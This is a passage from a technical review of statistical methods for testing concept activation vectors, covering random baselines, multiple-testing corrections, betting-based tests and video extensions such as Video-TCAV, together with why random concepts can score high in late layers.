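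Some of these "false" positives may be real, since Pfau and colleagues chose the pairs by intuition and acknowledge that they don't know what the network does with them. For example, sharks have plain skin, so GoogLeNet might well treat stripes as evidence against a shark. A rate of 100% for both colours and textures is harder to explain this way. Every result also passed the t-test when Pfau and colleagues repeated two of Kim and colleagues' experiments. However, the t-test did reject the layer mixed4a in the original zebra experiment.

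Pfau and colleagues suggest an untrained network as an alternative control, because it has not learned any link between the concept and the output. They add that CAV classifiers are often less accurate on untrained networks, so a low error rate there may not carry over to trained ones. An untrained network's random weights also make each logit rise in some directions and fall in others, so a stable concept direction can have a consistent effect that did not come from training.

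An analyst can check the test on arbitrary sets, where the correct answer is known. The analyst draws both the "concept" and the comparison examples from one population, runs the complete test, and repeats this with new sets a few hundred times. At a threshold of 0.05, about 5% of the repeats should be significant. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* does a related check on a component of an image network that seems to detect animals, applying the same tests to two separate groups of classes without animals.

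False negatives are harder to measure than false positives. In the repeated experiments, the permutation test found some concepts significant in only some layers. The test could be appropriately strict or it could be missing real effects, and we can't tell which because nobody knows whether GoogLeNet uses zigzags to recognise zebras. Researchers still use the t-test. Nicolson and colleagues cite Pfau and colleagues but use Welch's test, and Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) describe a two-tailed t-test as the last step of TCAV.

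### Many concepts, classes and layers

An analyst who tests 10 concepts for 5 classes in 6 layers makes 300 tests. If none of the concepts had any effect and each test were valid, a threshold of 0.05 would produce 15 false positives on average, and the threshold of 0.01 that Nicolson and colleagues use would produce three.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. It limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across those tests. Kim and colleagues divide by two and write that this controls the false discovery rate, but that is a different quantity, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Dividing by two also corrects for only two tests, far too few for a study of many concepts and layers.

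For 300 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.00017, and a rank test would need 5,999 random concepts to reach it. Permutation tests have the same problem. With 500 shuffles and the added 1 in the p-value formula, no result can be significant if a threshold of 0.05 is divided among more than 25 tests. Pfau and colleagues note that the number of shuffles has to grow with the number of layers, so in the worst case the total work grows with the square of the number of layers.

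If the analyst only wants to know whether a concept matters in at least one of six layers, a single test can replace the six and needs fewer random concepts. For each concept, real or random, the analyst records the score furthest from neutral in any layer, then ranks the real concept's score among the random ones. Because this is one test, 19 random concepts are again enough for a threshold of 0.05. The method also accounts for the similarity of neighbouring layers, which a Bonferroni correction does not. If random scores vary more in some layers than in others, the analyst should first rescale each layer's scores by their spread, calculated with the real concept's score included.

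Concepts can also be tested in groups. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) does this with the units of a layer, in a network that predicts the activity of DNA sequences. The procedure tests the whole layer, then smaller and smaller clusters of units, and it tests a cluster only if the larger cluster containing it was significant. The null hypothesis is that a cluster carries no information about the target beyond what the rest of the layer carries. Each cluster's significance threshold is proportional to its size. To control the family-wise error rate, the procedure needs only a grouping fixed in advance and a valid p-value for each group, so it could work for concepts too. With 20 concepts, five of them textures, and an overall level of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.0125 for "some texture matters" and 0.0025 for stripes alone.

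The same paper counts TCAV among the methods that don't state their statistical confidence. This overlooks Kim and colleagues' t-test, although the results for sharks and aprons partly support the criticism.

For a broad search, controlling the false discovery rate is often more practical. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts $m$ p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $0.05\,k/m$, and counts the $k$ smallest as significant. If 30 of 300 p-values are at or below 0.005, at least those 30 are significant. The procedure's standard guarantee requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a particular way, and p-values from scores that share random sets may not meet this condition.

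In *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023) control the same rate for concepts that a deep learning model has learned from images. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a variable that keeps its correlations with the other variables but adds no information about the outcome. To be selected, a concept has to be clearly more important than its own knockoff, which resembles a random baseline made separately for each concept.

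### Reporting the size of an effect

A p-value alone can be misleading, as the concept with a mean score of 0.52 shows. After 500 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its mean is 0.511 to 0.529, so the t-test can exclude 0.5 (p < 0.001). But if random concepts had normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, about 42% of them would score higher than 0.52.

The difference between the concept's average and the random average, together with the full spread of the random scores, shows much more clearly how the concept compares with its baseline. The numbers of runs, random concepts and tests also belong in the report, because each affects the p-value. The average size of the sensitivities is worth reporting as well, because the TCAV score ignores it.

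### Testing by betting

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) uses inputs as the samples in its tests. It represents a concept by a vector, either a CAV or the output of a text encoder such as CLIP's. The dot product of this vector with an input's activations measures how much of the concept the input contains. Let $Z_j$ be the amount of concept $j$ and $\hat Y$ the network's output for one class. The paper defines three null hypotheses using these variables.

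| Null hypothesis | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\hat Y$ is independent of $Z_j$ | Over all inputs, the amount of the concept carries no information about the output |
| $\hat Y$ is independent of $Z_j$, given the other concepts | The concept adds no information to that in the other concepts |
| For one input, also fixing $Z_j$ leaves the distribution of $\hat Y$ unchanged | Once some of the input's other concepts are fixed, this one makes no difference to the output |

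Their example for the second null is a network that recognises dogs. Images with sticks may score higher for "dog" because dogs often appear with sticks, but the sticks may add no information once the tail and paws are known.

The test is a game that starts with a wealth of 1. In each round of the test for the first null, a bettor stakes part of the wealth on a dependence between concept and output. The next two inputs decide the bet: the bettor wins if they show more dependence as observed than after swapping their concept amounts. Wealth changes according to

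$$K_t = K_{t-1}(1 + v_t\kappa_t)$$

where $v_t$ is the fraction staked and $\kappa_t$, between −1 and 1, is the payoff. If the null is true, swapping makes no systematic difference, so the expected payoff is zero. The probability that wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the analyst rejects the null once wealth reaches 20. A bettor who staked half the wealth each time and always received a payoff of 0.5 would get there in 14 rounds. Staking too much can be ruinous, and *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022), which describes the same stopping rule, warns that wealth may then shrink towards zero.

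The analyst may check the result after every round and stop at any time. This isn't valid with an ordinary t-test, because an analyst who keeps adding runs until the p-value drops below 0.05 gets too many false positives.

Teneggi and Sulam also use the game to rank concepts. They point out that p-values don't measure effect sizes, and treat a concept that reaches the threshold sooner as more important. They have no guarantees yet about these rejection times, which also depend on how the bettor measures dependence. In a simulation of the second null, a bettor who could detect only linear dependence never rejected it, however strongly the output depended on the concept. With $m$ concepts, the $k$-th rejection requires a wealth of $m/(\alpha k)$. For 20 concepts and $\alpha = 0.05$, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200 and the third 133. These thresholds control the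 false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another.

The evidence on false positives is clearer here than for sharks and aprons, because Teneggi and Sulam built artificial data in which they knew whether the output depended on the concept. When it did not, the test rejected the first null hypothesis less than 5% of the time over 100 repetitions with up to 1,000 samples each.

Still, independence is a different null hypothesis from the one tested with a random baseline. If the class output is linear in the activations with weights $w$, and the activations have covariance $\Sigma$, the covariance between the output and the amount of a concept with vector $c$ is $w^\top\Sigma c$. This is almost never exactly zero for a random vector, so given enough inputs, a good test would reject independence for nearly every random CAV as well. To find out whether "striped" stands out from arbitrary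 directions, the analyst would have to run the same test on random concepts and compare how quickly it rejects independence for each.

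## How are random concepts drawn from unrelated video classes, and what have they shown?

A video classifier takes a sequence of frames and predicts an activity, such as playing tennis. The concept sets and random concepts used to test it consist of short clips. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, extended TCAV to these classifiers as Video-TCAV. They scored still pictures and moving clips of tennis players, rackets and balls alongside a random concept. With the still pictures, the random concept remained important up to the last layer they tested.

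The limits of Grad-CAM, a method that produces saliency maps, motivated the use of concepts. In one tennis video, Grad-CAM highlighted the moving rackets, but in another it highlighted the court and missed the players. Each map also explains only one video, and it doesn't show whether a highlighted racket matters because it is present or because it is swinging.

### How Video-TCAV cuts concepts out of videos

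Saha and colleagues study one class, "playing tennis", in three layers of a Video Swin Transformer trained on Kinetics-400, a collection of videos of 400 human activities.

They find their concepts with YOLO-v7, an object detector that draws boxes around 80 kinds of object. They run it on tennis videos from a part of the test set reserved for making concepts, and keep the boxes around people, tennis rackets and balls. Because the detector makes mistakes, they check every clip by hand.

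For a static concept, they crop the object from a single frame and repeat the crop to make a video, since the network accepts only video. For a dynamic concept, they follow one object through consecutive frames and crop it from each. The crops vary in size, so the clip is the size of the largest one, and the smaller ones are centred and padded.

Each concept has 25 to 30 clips, and Saha and colleagues compute the scores on 30 tennis videos. The choice of videos alone gives a score a standard error of up to 0.09, so small differences between concepts mean little.

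### Which clips made up the random concept

Saha and colleagues describe the random clips in two ways. When explaining how they generated concepts, they write that the random sets come from all the detector's other boxes. When describing the experiment, they write that they drew 30 clips from their entire corpus of concepts, including activities unrelated to tennis, such as dining and dancing.

These descriptions could lead to quite different random concepts. Other boxes from the tennis videos might show a bench or a chair with part of a tennis court behind it. Sampling from the whole corpus would include scenes from other activities, but the corpus also contains the tennis concepts, so a "random" clip could show a racket. The paper doesn't state how many activities the corpus covers or whether the draw excluded the concepts being tested.

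Saha and colleagues use relative CAVs, so the random concept also has a different role than in most image studies. If the other concepts in the comparison are a person, a racket and a ball, the random concept's CAV points from the pooled tennis clips towards the random clips, so its neutral score is not necessarily 0.5.

### What the scores showed

Saha and colleagues made three comparisons.

| Concepts compared | Earlier layers | Last layer tested |
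|---|---|---|
| Static tennis concepts and a random concept | Hard to tell from the random concept | The random concept is still important |
| Dynamic tennis concepts and a random concept | Easier to tell from the random concept, but otherwise similar to the static case | The tennis concepts are much more important, and the random concept is negligible |
| Static and dynamic versions of one concept | The dynamic version scores higher in most layers | Only the dynamic version has a positive influence |

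They conclude that a still picture provides context (a racket suggests tennis) but isn't enough to identify the exact action. In their view, the random concept's lasting importance confirms that static features don't fully distinguish between actions. They also compare the growing importance of motion in later layers to human vision, where brain area V1 processes visual features first and area V5/MT handles motion later.

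The results for dynamic concepts fit this interpretation. The late score of the static random concept is weaker support, because other factors could explain it, including the use of relative CAVs.

Directly comparing static and dynamic versions needs care for a similar reason. When only two concepts are compared, their relative CAVs are opposites, so if the moving racket scores near 1, the still one must score near 0. But the still racket could have a positive influence when compared with ordinary still pictures.

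Saha and colleagues checked their scores using 10 other random sets and a two-sided t-test with a Bonferroni correction. The concepts passed at p < 0.05 and the random CAVs did not. That failure is somewhat reassuring, because a t-test with 10 runs can pass arbitrary sets far too often. But the published test results cover only the dynamic concepts, so the claim that static concepts are hard to tell from a random one rests on comparing bars in a chart, without printed scores.

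The study covers one class and one network. Saha and colleagues call the results preliminary and recommend experiments with other video models.

### How often a random draw contains the target class

An analyst who draws random clips from many classes will sometimes pick the class under test. Suppose the analyst draws $n$ clips independently, and a share $q$ of the pool belongs to the classes that should stay out. The chance of picking at least one such clip is

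$$1-(1-q)^n$$

For 30 clips drawn evenly from 400 classes, the chance that at least one comes from the target class is about 7%. The chance that at least one comes from any of ten related classes, which for tennis might be other racket and ball sports, is about 53%. The last row of the table shows an invented corpus of ten equally common concepts, three of which are about tennis.

| Clips that should stay out | Share of the pool | Expected number among 30 | Chance of at least one |
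|---|---|---|---|
| The target class | 1/400 | 0.075 | 7% |
| Ten related classes | 10/400 | 0.75 | 53% |
| Three tennis concepts in a corpus of ten | 3/10 | 9 | Over 99.9% |

The risk grows with repeated draws. With ten random sets of 30 clips, the chance that at least one contains a clip of the target class is about 53%, and with 50 sets it is about 98%.

One stray clip rarely matters, because it moves the average of 30 clips by only a thirtieth of its distance from the others. The average already varies by chance, with a standard deviation about 0.18 times that of a single clip. A stray clip would have to lie about 5.5 single-clip standard deviations from the rest to shift the average by that much.

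Nine tennis clips out of 30 are a bigger problem because, if they resemble the tennis concepts on the other side of the comparison, they shorten a difference-of-means CAV by 30% on average, as stray examples of a concept do in a comparison set. A fitted classifier may also receive the same clip under both labels, which makes its accuracy harder to interpret.

Drawing the random concept only from clearly unrelated classes removes such clips, but it can bias the baseline, as in the earlier zebra example.

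### What video adds to sampling

Video clips can differ in every way pictures can, and also in how they change over time. The most important difference is whether anything moves. Suppose a racket adds a vector $r$ to the mean activation of a set of clips, and movement of any kind adds a vector $u$. A CAV computed as a difference of means is then as follows.

| Concept clips | Comparison clips | CAV |
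|---|---|---|
| Still racket | Still random objects | $r$ |
| Moving racket | Moving random objects | $r$ |
| Moving racket | Still random objects | $r+u$ |
| Still racket | Moving random objects | $r-u$ |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of the racket. If movement favours tennis, the third row overstates the importance of the moving racket, and the fourth understates the importance of the still one. Analysts should therefore compare static concepts with static random clips, and dynamic concepts with dynamic ones.

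A mixed random set causes a milder version of the same problem. If half its clips are still, the CAV is $r+u/2$ for the moving racket and $r-u/2$ for the still one. The dynamic concept would then seem more important even if the network responded to moving and still rackets equally. Saha and colleagues don't say whether they used separate random sets for their static and dynamic comparisons.

Two sets of moving clips can also differ in how much movement they show. Dancers move more than people at a dinner table, and tennis players probably do too. To match the amount of movement, the analyst can measure the average change between consecutive frames and draw random clips from the same range as the concept clips.

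A crop that follows a racket keeps it near the centre while the background moves, as if the camera were tracking the racket. A random clip from a fixed camera lacks this background motion, which complicates the comparison. Cutting the random clips with the same tracker, as Saha and colleagues appear to have done, solves the problem.

Padding can also look like motion, because the border in a dynamic concept clip grows and shrinks as the crop changes size. A repeated still crop has no changing border, so any difference between static and dynamic rackets may be partly due to the border. A better static version would repeat one frame from the finished dynamic clip, including its padding.

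Clip length and frame rate determine how fast a movement appears to the network. Sixteen consecutive frames cover about half a second at 30 frames per second and about one second at 15, so the same swing moves the racket twice as far between frames at the lower rate. Still clips are unaffected because all their frames are identical. For moving clips, the analyst should convert all videos to one frame rate and sample the same number of frames over the same length of time.

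Finally, 30 clips may contain less information than 30 pictures, because several can come from one video and share its people, lighting and background. If the analyst takes $m$ clips from each video and their activations have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ clips give an average about as precise as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent clips. With five clips from each of six videos and a correlation of 0.5, the 30 clips are worth only ten. Taking one clip per video avoids this loss.

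### Separating motion from changes in appearance

A moving object also looks different from frame to frame, so even well-matched moving clips don't prove that a direction represents motion. A network might have separate features for "racket on the left" and "racket on the right", which would activate in turn as the racket crossed the picture. Li, Ren and Shakhnarovich (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test*, call this the coupling problem and address it by controlling how they sample the clips.

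Li and colleagues' clips show a white ball moving across a grey background. In a careless sample, the balls might all start on the left and accelerate to the right. A feature that responded to balls on the right would then correlate with speed, even though it contained no information about motion. To avoid this, the researchers draw starting positions evenly from an area larger than the screen, so that some balls start off-screen and the ball is equally likely to be at any visible position in every frame.

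A feature that depends only on the ball's current position therefore has the same expected activation $\mu$ in every frame. Let $\tau_t$ be a property of the motion in frame $t$, such as speed, and $\bar\tau$ its average over the $T$ frames of a clip. The expected covariance of the feature with that property is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(\tau_t-\bar\tau)=0$$

because deviations from an average add up to zero. If the measured covariance differs significantly from zero, the feature must depend on more than the current frame.

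Li and colleagues applied this test to every axis (single activation) in the last layer of several video networks, using 3,000 clips of 16 frames each and five properties of motion. The test flagged between 29% and 92% of the axes as temporal, depending on the network. It flagged none of the 768 axes in DINOv2, an image network that processes each frame separately. DINOv2 is a stronger negative control than a concept and class that seem unrelated, because its design prevents it from representing motion.

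A flagged direction contains information about motion, but the network may not use it to choose a class. To check whether it does, Li and colleagues erased groups of sparse autoencoder features and measured accuracy on 1,740 videos from Something-Something-v2, a dataset of people handling objects. Their baselines included features that showed little sign of motion and features picked at random from those the test had not flagged.

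| Network | Nothing erased | Temporal features erased | Features with little sign of motion erased | Random unflagged features erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE (fine-tuned) | 62.9% | 57.2% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| V-JEPA2 | 68.1% | 57.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% |
| TimeSformer | 49.5% | 46.0% | 45.5% | 49.0% |

Erasing the temporal features lowered accuracy in all three networks, but only VideoMAE lost clearly more accuracy this way than from erasing either random features or features with little sign of motion. In TimeSformer, erasing temporal features lowered accuracy more than erasing random ones, but about as much as erasing features with little sign of motion. In V-JEPA2, erasing random features lowered accuracy at least as much as erasing temporal ones. Without these baselines, all three networks would have seemed to depend on the temporal features. Each accuracy has a standard error of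 about 1.2 percentage points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

These results are compatible with the tennis study, which used another network and a richer kind of motion than a moving ball. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed temporal features that the networks do use. Still, the results make it risky to generalise from one network's last layer to all video networks. The choice of dataset matters too. *Static and Dynamic Concepts for Self-supervised Video Representation Learning* (2022) tested learned concepts on three datasets and found that on one, the diving dataset Diving-48, recognition depended mainly on dynamic concepts and static ones were nearly useless.

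### Random videos as the comparison set

*Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (Ji, Wang and Kato, 2023) extends ACE from images to video and uses random videos only as the comparison set. An earlier version of the paper (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls the method 3D-ACE.

The method cuts each video into connected regions that extend over several frames, such as a swinging arm. It enlarges each region to the network's input size and fills the empty space with the average image value. It then groups similar regions from the same class into 25 concepts and keeps 40 regions per concept. To learn CAVs, Ji and colleagues contrast these regions with 50 groups of random videos from HMDB, a different video dataset.

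Taking the comparison videos from another dataset makes them less likely to show the class. But like ACE, the design compares padded regions with whole videos, and this difference in format could raise or lower the scores of all concepts in a class.

But it doesn't completely determine the scores. For the class "bending back", the two highest-scoring concepts reached 0.94 and 0.89, and the two lowest reached 0.26 and 0.25. An analyst could find the neutral value for this design by cutting regions at random from videos of many classes, padding them in the same way and scoring them against the same HMDB videos.

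Ji and colleagues also check their ranking of concepts against a random order. They start with a blank video and add the regions of one concept at a time, with the highest-scoring concepts first, the lowest-scoring first, or in random order. If the scores reflect importance, adding the highest-scoring concepts first should restore the network's accuracy fastest. The table shows accuracy on 480 test videos from ten classes after five concepts are added.

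| Network | Highest scores first | Random order | Lowest scores first | Complete video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 58.5% | 55.8% | 52.3% | 79.6% |
| R3D | 46.7% | 41.3% | 41.5% | 75.6% |
| I3D | 61.9% | 56.7% | 55.8% | 85.6% |

For I3D, the top five concepts restore 72% of the original accuracy, in line with the figure of over 70% given in the earlier version of the paper. Five concepts in random order restore 66%, so most of the recovery comes from showing any five concepts of the class, and the ranking adds about 6 percentage points. With a single concept, the ranking gives I3D no advantage, because the top concept reaches 23.3% and a random one 25.8%.

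Removing concepts from complete videos gives a similar result. After five removals, I3D's accuracy is 41.9% if the highest-scoring concepts are removed first and 44.0% if the order is random. The scores seem to contain some information about importance, but much less than a comparison with a blank video would suggest.

### Random crops and random masks

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) compares its method, VTCD, with a random baseline. VTCD, which doesn't need CAVs, divides a layer's activations into connected regions of space and time, then groups similar regions from different videos into concepts. The baseline instead cuts random crops out of the videos, as several earlier methods did for images. The comparison tests whether regions based on the network's activations produce better concepts than random crops.

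TCOW, one of the networks Kowal and colleagues studied, tracks objects that disappear behind or inside others. They measured how well the best discovered concepts matched the true outlines of these objects by dividing the area the two share by the total area the two cover together.

| Object | Random crops | VTCD | TCOW's own tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked object | 3.0% | 19.2% | 36.8% |
| Objects that hide it from view | 31.5% | 69.7% | 76.8% |
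| Containers | 43.3% | 73.8% | 78.2% |

VTCD does much better than the baseline for all three kinds of object. Compared with the baseline, an overlap of 40% would be poor for a container but excellent for the tracked object.

Kowal and colleagues mask random groups of concepts across all layers, usually 4,000 times, and record how much the network's performance drops. They rate each concept's importance by the drops that occur when it is masked. Masking one concept at a time has little effect in a transformer because other parts of the network carry similar information, and masking many at once removes these substitutes. The resulting ranking clearly beats a baseline that removes concepts in random order.

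The importance of each layer depended on the network. In VideoMAE, which classifies actions, concepts in layers 6 and 12 (the last) were the most important on average. In TCOW, which tracks objects, layer 3 was by far the most important and the last layer the least. Kowal and colleagues suggest that tracking relies on information about position and objects from the early and middle layers, while classifying actions requires detailed concepts of events in the last layers.

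The VideoMAE result fits the increase in importance that Saha and colleagues found for moving tennis concepts. But it is an average over all discovered concepts in a layer, so we can't tell from it whether motion caused the late peak.

VTCD also provides evidence that position in the frame matters. The third most important concept in both networks was a region of the frame that stayed fixed over time. If the concept clips always show their object in the centre, the random clips should too.

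### Other uses in 2025 and 2026

Some recent video studies build concepts into the network, so they don't need a separate CAV for each concept. A concept bottleneck model first computes how active each concept is and then predicts the action from those activations. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) divides the concepts into motion, objects and scenes. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) adds a component that shows when each concept becomes important in a video.

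"Random" can also refer to how researchers choose concepts for a user study. In *TraCE* (2026), a study of movement concepts, participants rated how well a concept matched the four clips that activated it most. The researchers picked the concepts at random within each type. This prevents them from showing only their best examples, but it doesn't provide a null distribution.

The study of lecture videos by Glandorf and colleagues includes random concepts. They tune the penalty on large weights when fitting a concept's CAV, then use the same penalty for its random counterpart. This precaution is useful because the penalty can change a CAV's direction. They also correct for 150 tests, which lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0003. Cuts between slides, a dynamic concept, had a less decisive influence in the hidden layer than in the input features. So dynamic concepts don't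 always become more important with depth, although their small classifier is hardly comparable to a deep video network.

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) learns a CAV in VideoMAE for physically impossible events. The examples are matched pairs of computer-generated scenes, one possible and one impossible, so the two sets are much more alike than a concept set and unrelated videos would be.

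Alam also reports an angle of 85 degrees between the CAV and a random unit vector, where about 90 would be expected, and takes the difference as a sign that the CAV is semantically structured. The angle can't show this, because a vector drawn uniformly from all directions has the same distribution of angles with every fixed vector, meaningful or not. In a layer with 768 activations, the angle is typically within about two degrees of 90, and it deviates by five degrees or more in roughly one draw out of 60. The 85 degrees therefore reflects an unusual draw and gives no information about physics. A more informative baseline would shuffle the labels "possible" and "impossible" within the matched pairs, learn a new CAV after each shuffle, and compare its accuracy on held-out pairs with that of the original CAV.

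## Why can a random concept keep a high score in late layers?

When Saha and colleagues tested still clips of tennis players, rackets and balls, the random concept stayed important up to the last layer. They took this as confirmation that static features don't fully distinguish between actions. Their argument depends on the assumption that a random concept becomes less important towards the output unless the real concepts are weak.

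That assumption is wrong for ordinary CAVs. An analyst trains an ordinary random CAV on random clips alone, so its score can't depend on how informative rackets are. The score averages 0.5 in both the first and last layers. On a bar chart from 0 to 1, a score of 0.5 looks like moderate importance, but a concept with no influence would produce the same bar. Saha and colleagues charted their scores without giving numbers, so part of the "persistence" may be a score near 0.5.

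However, they used relative CAVs, which do link the random concept's score to the scores of the others, so their interpretation could be partly right. But the structure of the last layers, the contents of the random clips and chance can each also produce a high score, even if still rackets are very informative to the network.

### When only a linear output follows the layer

Many networks compute the class logit from the activations $a$ of their second-to-last layer as a weighted sum:

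$$z_k = w_k \cdot a + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are fixed after training. The gradient of the logit is therefore $w_k$ for every input, so every input has the same sensitivity to a CAV $v$, namely $w_k \cdot v$. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove in *E-TCAV* that the TCAV score is therefore 1 if $w_k \cdot v$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't depend on which inputs of the class are used, or how many.

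A random CAV with a symmetric distribution is equally likely to point in either direction, so it scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. This gives the largest variance possible for scores between 0 and 1. Two analysts using different random clips could therefore report opposite results from the same layer, with the random concept raising the logit for every video in one report and for none in the other.

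This can also happen before the second-to-last layer. In networks such as ResNet, the last convolutional layer has a vector of activations for each position in the picture, and the network averages these vectors before computing the logits. Averaging is linear, so the gradient at each position is $w_k$ divided by the number of positions, which is again the same for every input. Batch normalisation rescales each activation by constants that are fixed after training, so it also keeps the gradient the same for every input. Max pooling keeps only the largest value of each activation across positions, so its gradient depends on where in the picture that value occurs, and scores between 0 and 1 become possible.

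Layer normalisation is an intermediate case. It subtracts the mean of an input's activations and divides by their standard deviation, both of which differ between inputs. If only this step and a linear output follow, we can work out that the sensitivity of an input with activations $x$ has the same sign as

$$\cos(w, v) - \cos(w, x)\,\cos(x, v)$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, each vector has had its own mean subtracted, and $w$ includes the fixed scaling that usually accompanies the normalisation. The first term is the same for all inputs. Suppose it is 0.03, and the cosine similarity between the class weights and a typical input is 0.3. The sign then changes only for inputs whose cosine similarity to the CAV exceeds 0.1. In a layer with 1,000 activations, two directions drawn uniformly at random rarely come that close. Real inputs and real random CAVs share the directions of high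 variance, so sign changes are more common than this suggests, but many scores will still lie near 0 or 1.

The Video Swin Transformer, which Saha and colleagues studied, applies layer normalisation after its last block, then averages over positions and computes the logits. Each single-run score in that layer had to be exactly 0 or 1 if they read the activations after the normalisation, but could fall in between if they read them before it.

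Nicolson and colleagues left layers with this property out of their analyses because TCAV requires sensitivities that differ between inputs, whereas Aslam and colleagues recommend the second-to-last layer as a fast substitute for the layers just before it, since one dot product replaces a separate gradient for each input. This shortcut seems reasonable for a real concept with a stable CAV, but the second-to-last layer is the worst choice for a random concept because averaging over the inputs there removes no noise.

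In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) applied Captum's version of TCAV, with its default settings, to 13 skin-lesion classifiers. They found that 95.8% of the scores were exactly 0 or 1. A constant gradient would produce such scores, but so would gradients that vary but agree in sign.

They trained one of their classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, so it had no real link between concepts and disease to learn. Its largest TCAV effect was still 0.89 times the median for the classifiers trained on true labels (0.83 times with Rahman and colleagues' own implementation). They ran TCAV on only one classifier with shuffled labels, so the exact ratio means little, but the result suggests that a network can produce an extreme score without having learned anything about the concept.

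### Relative CAVs make the scores compete

Suppose an analyst compares $k$ concepts with equally large sets, and learns each CAV as the concept's mean activation minus the mean of all the others. If $m_i$ is the mean activation of concept $i$ and $\bar m$ is the average of all $k$ means, then

$$v_i = m_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} m_j = \frac{k}{k-1}\,(m_i - \bar m)$$

The CAVs are deviations from an average, so they add up to zero. The sensitivities of any one input also add up to zero, because each is the dot product of a CAV with the same gradient. Unless an input's sensitivities are all zero, at least one is positive and at least one is negative. The $k$ scores therefore add up to at least 1 and at most $k-1$, or exactly 1 when there are two concepts.

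A concept's sensitivity is positive when its examples lie further along the gradient than the average concept's examples. The weaker the other concepts are, the easier this is. The table shows an invented layer in which all tennis videos have the same gradient. The "response" is the dot product of this gradient with a concept's mean activation.

| Concept | Still clips: response | Relative sensitivity | Score | Moving clips: response | Relative sensitivity | Score |
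|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 0.750 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.050 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Racket | 0.300 | −0.4 | 0 | 1.575 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ball | 0.525 | −0.1 | 0 | 1.350 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Random | 0.825 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.825 | −0.5 | 0 |

The random concept's score falls from 1 to 0 between the two halves of the table, even though the response to the random clips is 0.825 in both. It falls only because the responses to the tennis concepts are stronger in the second half, which raises the average. An analyst who reported both that moving tennis concepts gain importance and that the random concept loses it would be counting the same change twice. The player's score also falls, even though the network responds more strongly to the moving player than to the still one.

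This also affects how to read the random concept's "negligible" importance compared with moving clips. If its score there is near 0, the concept consistently counts against the class, as one would expect of clips that don't show tennis.

The CAVs sum to exactly zero only under certain conditions. If the sets differ in size, a weighted sum is zero instead, and because all the weights are positive, every input still needs at least one positive and one negative sensitivity. Ridge regression also keeps the plain sum at zero if it weights all examples equally, uses the same penalty throughout and doesn't penalise the constant term. With three or more concepts, support vector machines and logistic regression need not give a zero sum, but the concepts still compete because each supplies comparison examples for the others. Saha and colleagues don't name the classifier they used.

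### Motion, courts and people in the random clips

In a relative comparison, the random CAV includes anything that the random clips contain and the tennis clips lack. Movement is the most important possible difference, because Saha and colleagues may have compared the same mixture of still and moving random clips with both the still and the moving tennis clips.

Let $r$ be the average amount by which tennis objects raise the logit compared with other objects, $u$ the amount by which movement raises it, and $q$ the share of random clips that move. Ignoring sampling noise, the sensitivity to the random concept is

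$$qu - r \quad \text{(still tennis clips)}, \qquad (q-1)u - r \quad \text{(moving tennis clips)}$$

With $r = 0.4$, $u = 1$ and half of the random clips moving, the two values are 0.1 and −0.9. The random concept would score 1 next to still tennis clips and 0 next to moving ones, which matches the published pattern. Yet still tennis objects do raise the logit in this example, just by less than movement raises it on average across the random clips.

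If this is what happened, the random concept's score in late layers reflects the importance of motion. Saha and colleagues would then be right that motion matters in the last layer, but the random concept's score would not be evidence that still rackets are uninformative.

The tennis court could have a similar effect. If the random clips were the detector's other boxes in tennis videos, they may show much more of the court than a tight crop of a ball. The Grad-CAM map highlighted the court, so the network may use the court as evidence of tennis. If it does, such clips could raise the logit more than a ball does.

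The random concept's clips of dining and dancing show people, as do the clips of players, but most crops of balls and rackets show at most a hand. If the network associates people with tennis, their presence raises the random concept's score. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem that a concept's CAV score includes the contribution of concepts correlated with it.

Contamination of the random clips with clips of the tennis concepts can raise a low random score towards 0.5, but on average it can't push the score above 0.5. Stray tennis clips shorten the expected random CAV in proportion to their share, without changing its direction. Suppose the sensitivity for clean random clips would average two standard deviations below zero, so that sampling noise makes it positive 2% of the time. With 30% contamination, the average would be 1.4 standard deviations below zero, and the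 sensitivity would be positive 8% of the time. With 90% contamination, it would be positive 42% of the time. For the score to average above 0.5, the random clips must contain more of something that raises the network's output than the tennis concepts do.

### One random set gives one draw

Even a perfectly chosen random concept can score high by luck, and checking several layers does little to rule this out. The same 30 clips pass through every layer, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. If the clips happen to resemble tennis videos in one layer, perhaps because several show an outstretched arm, the resemblance will probably persist in the next.

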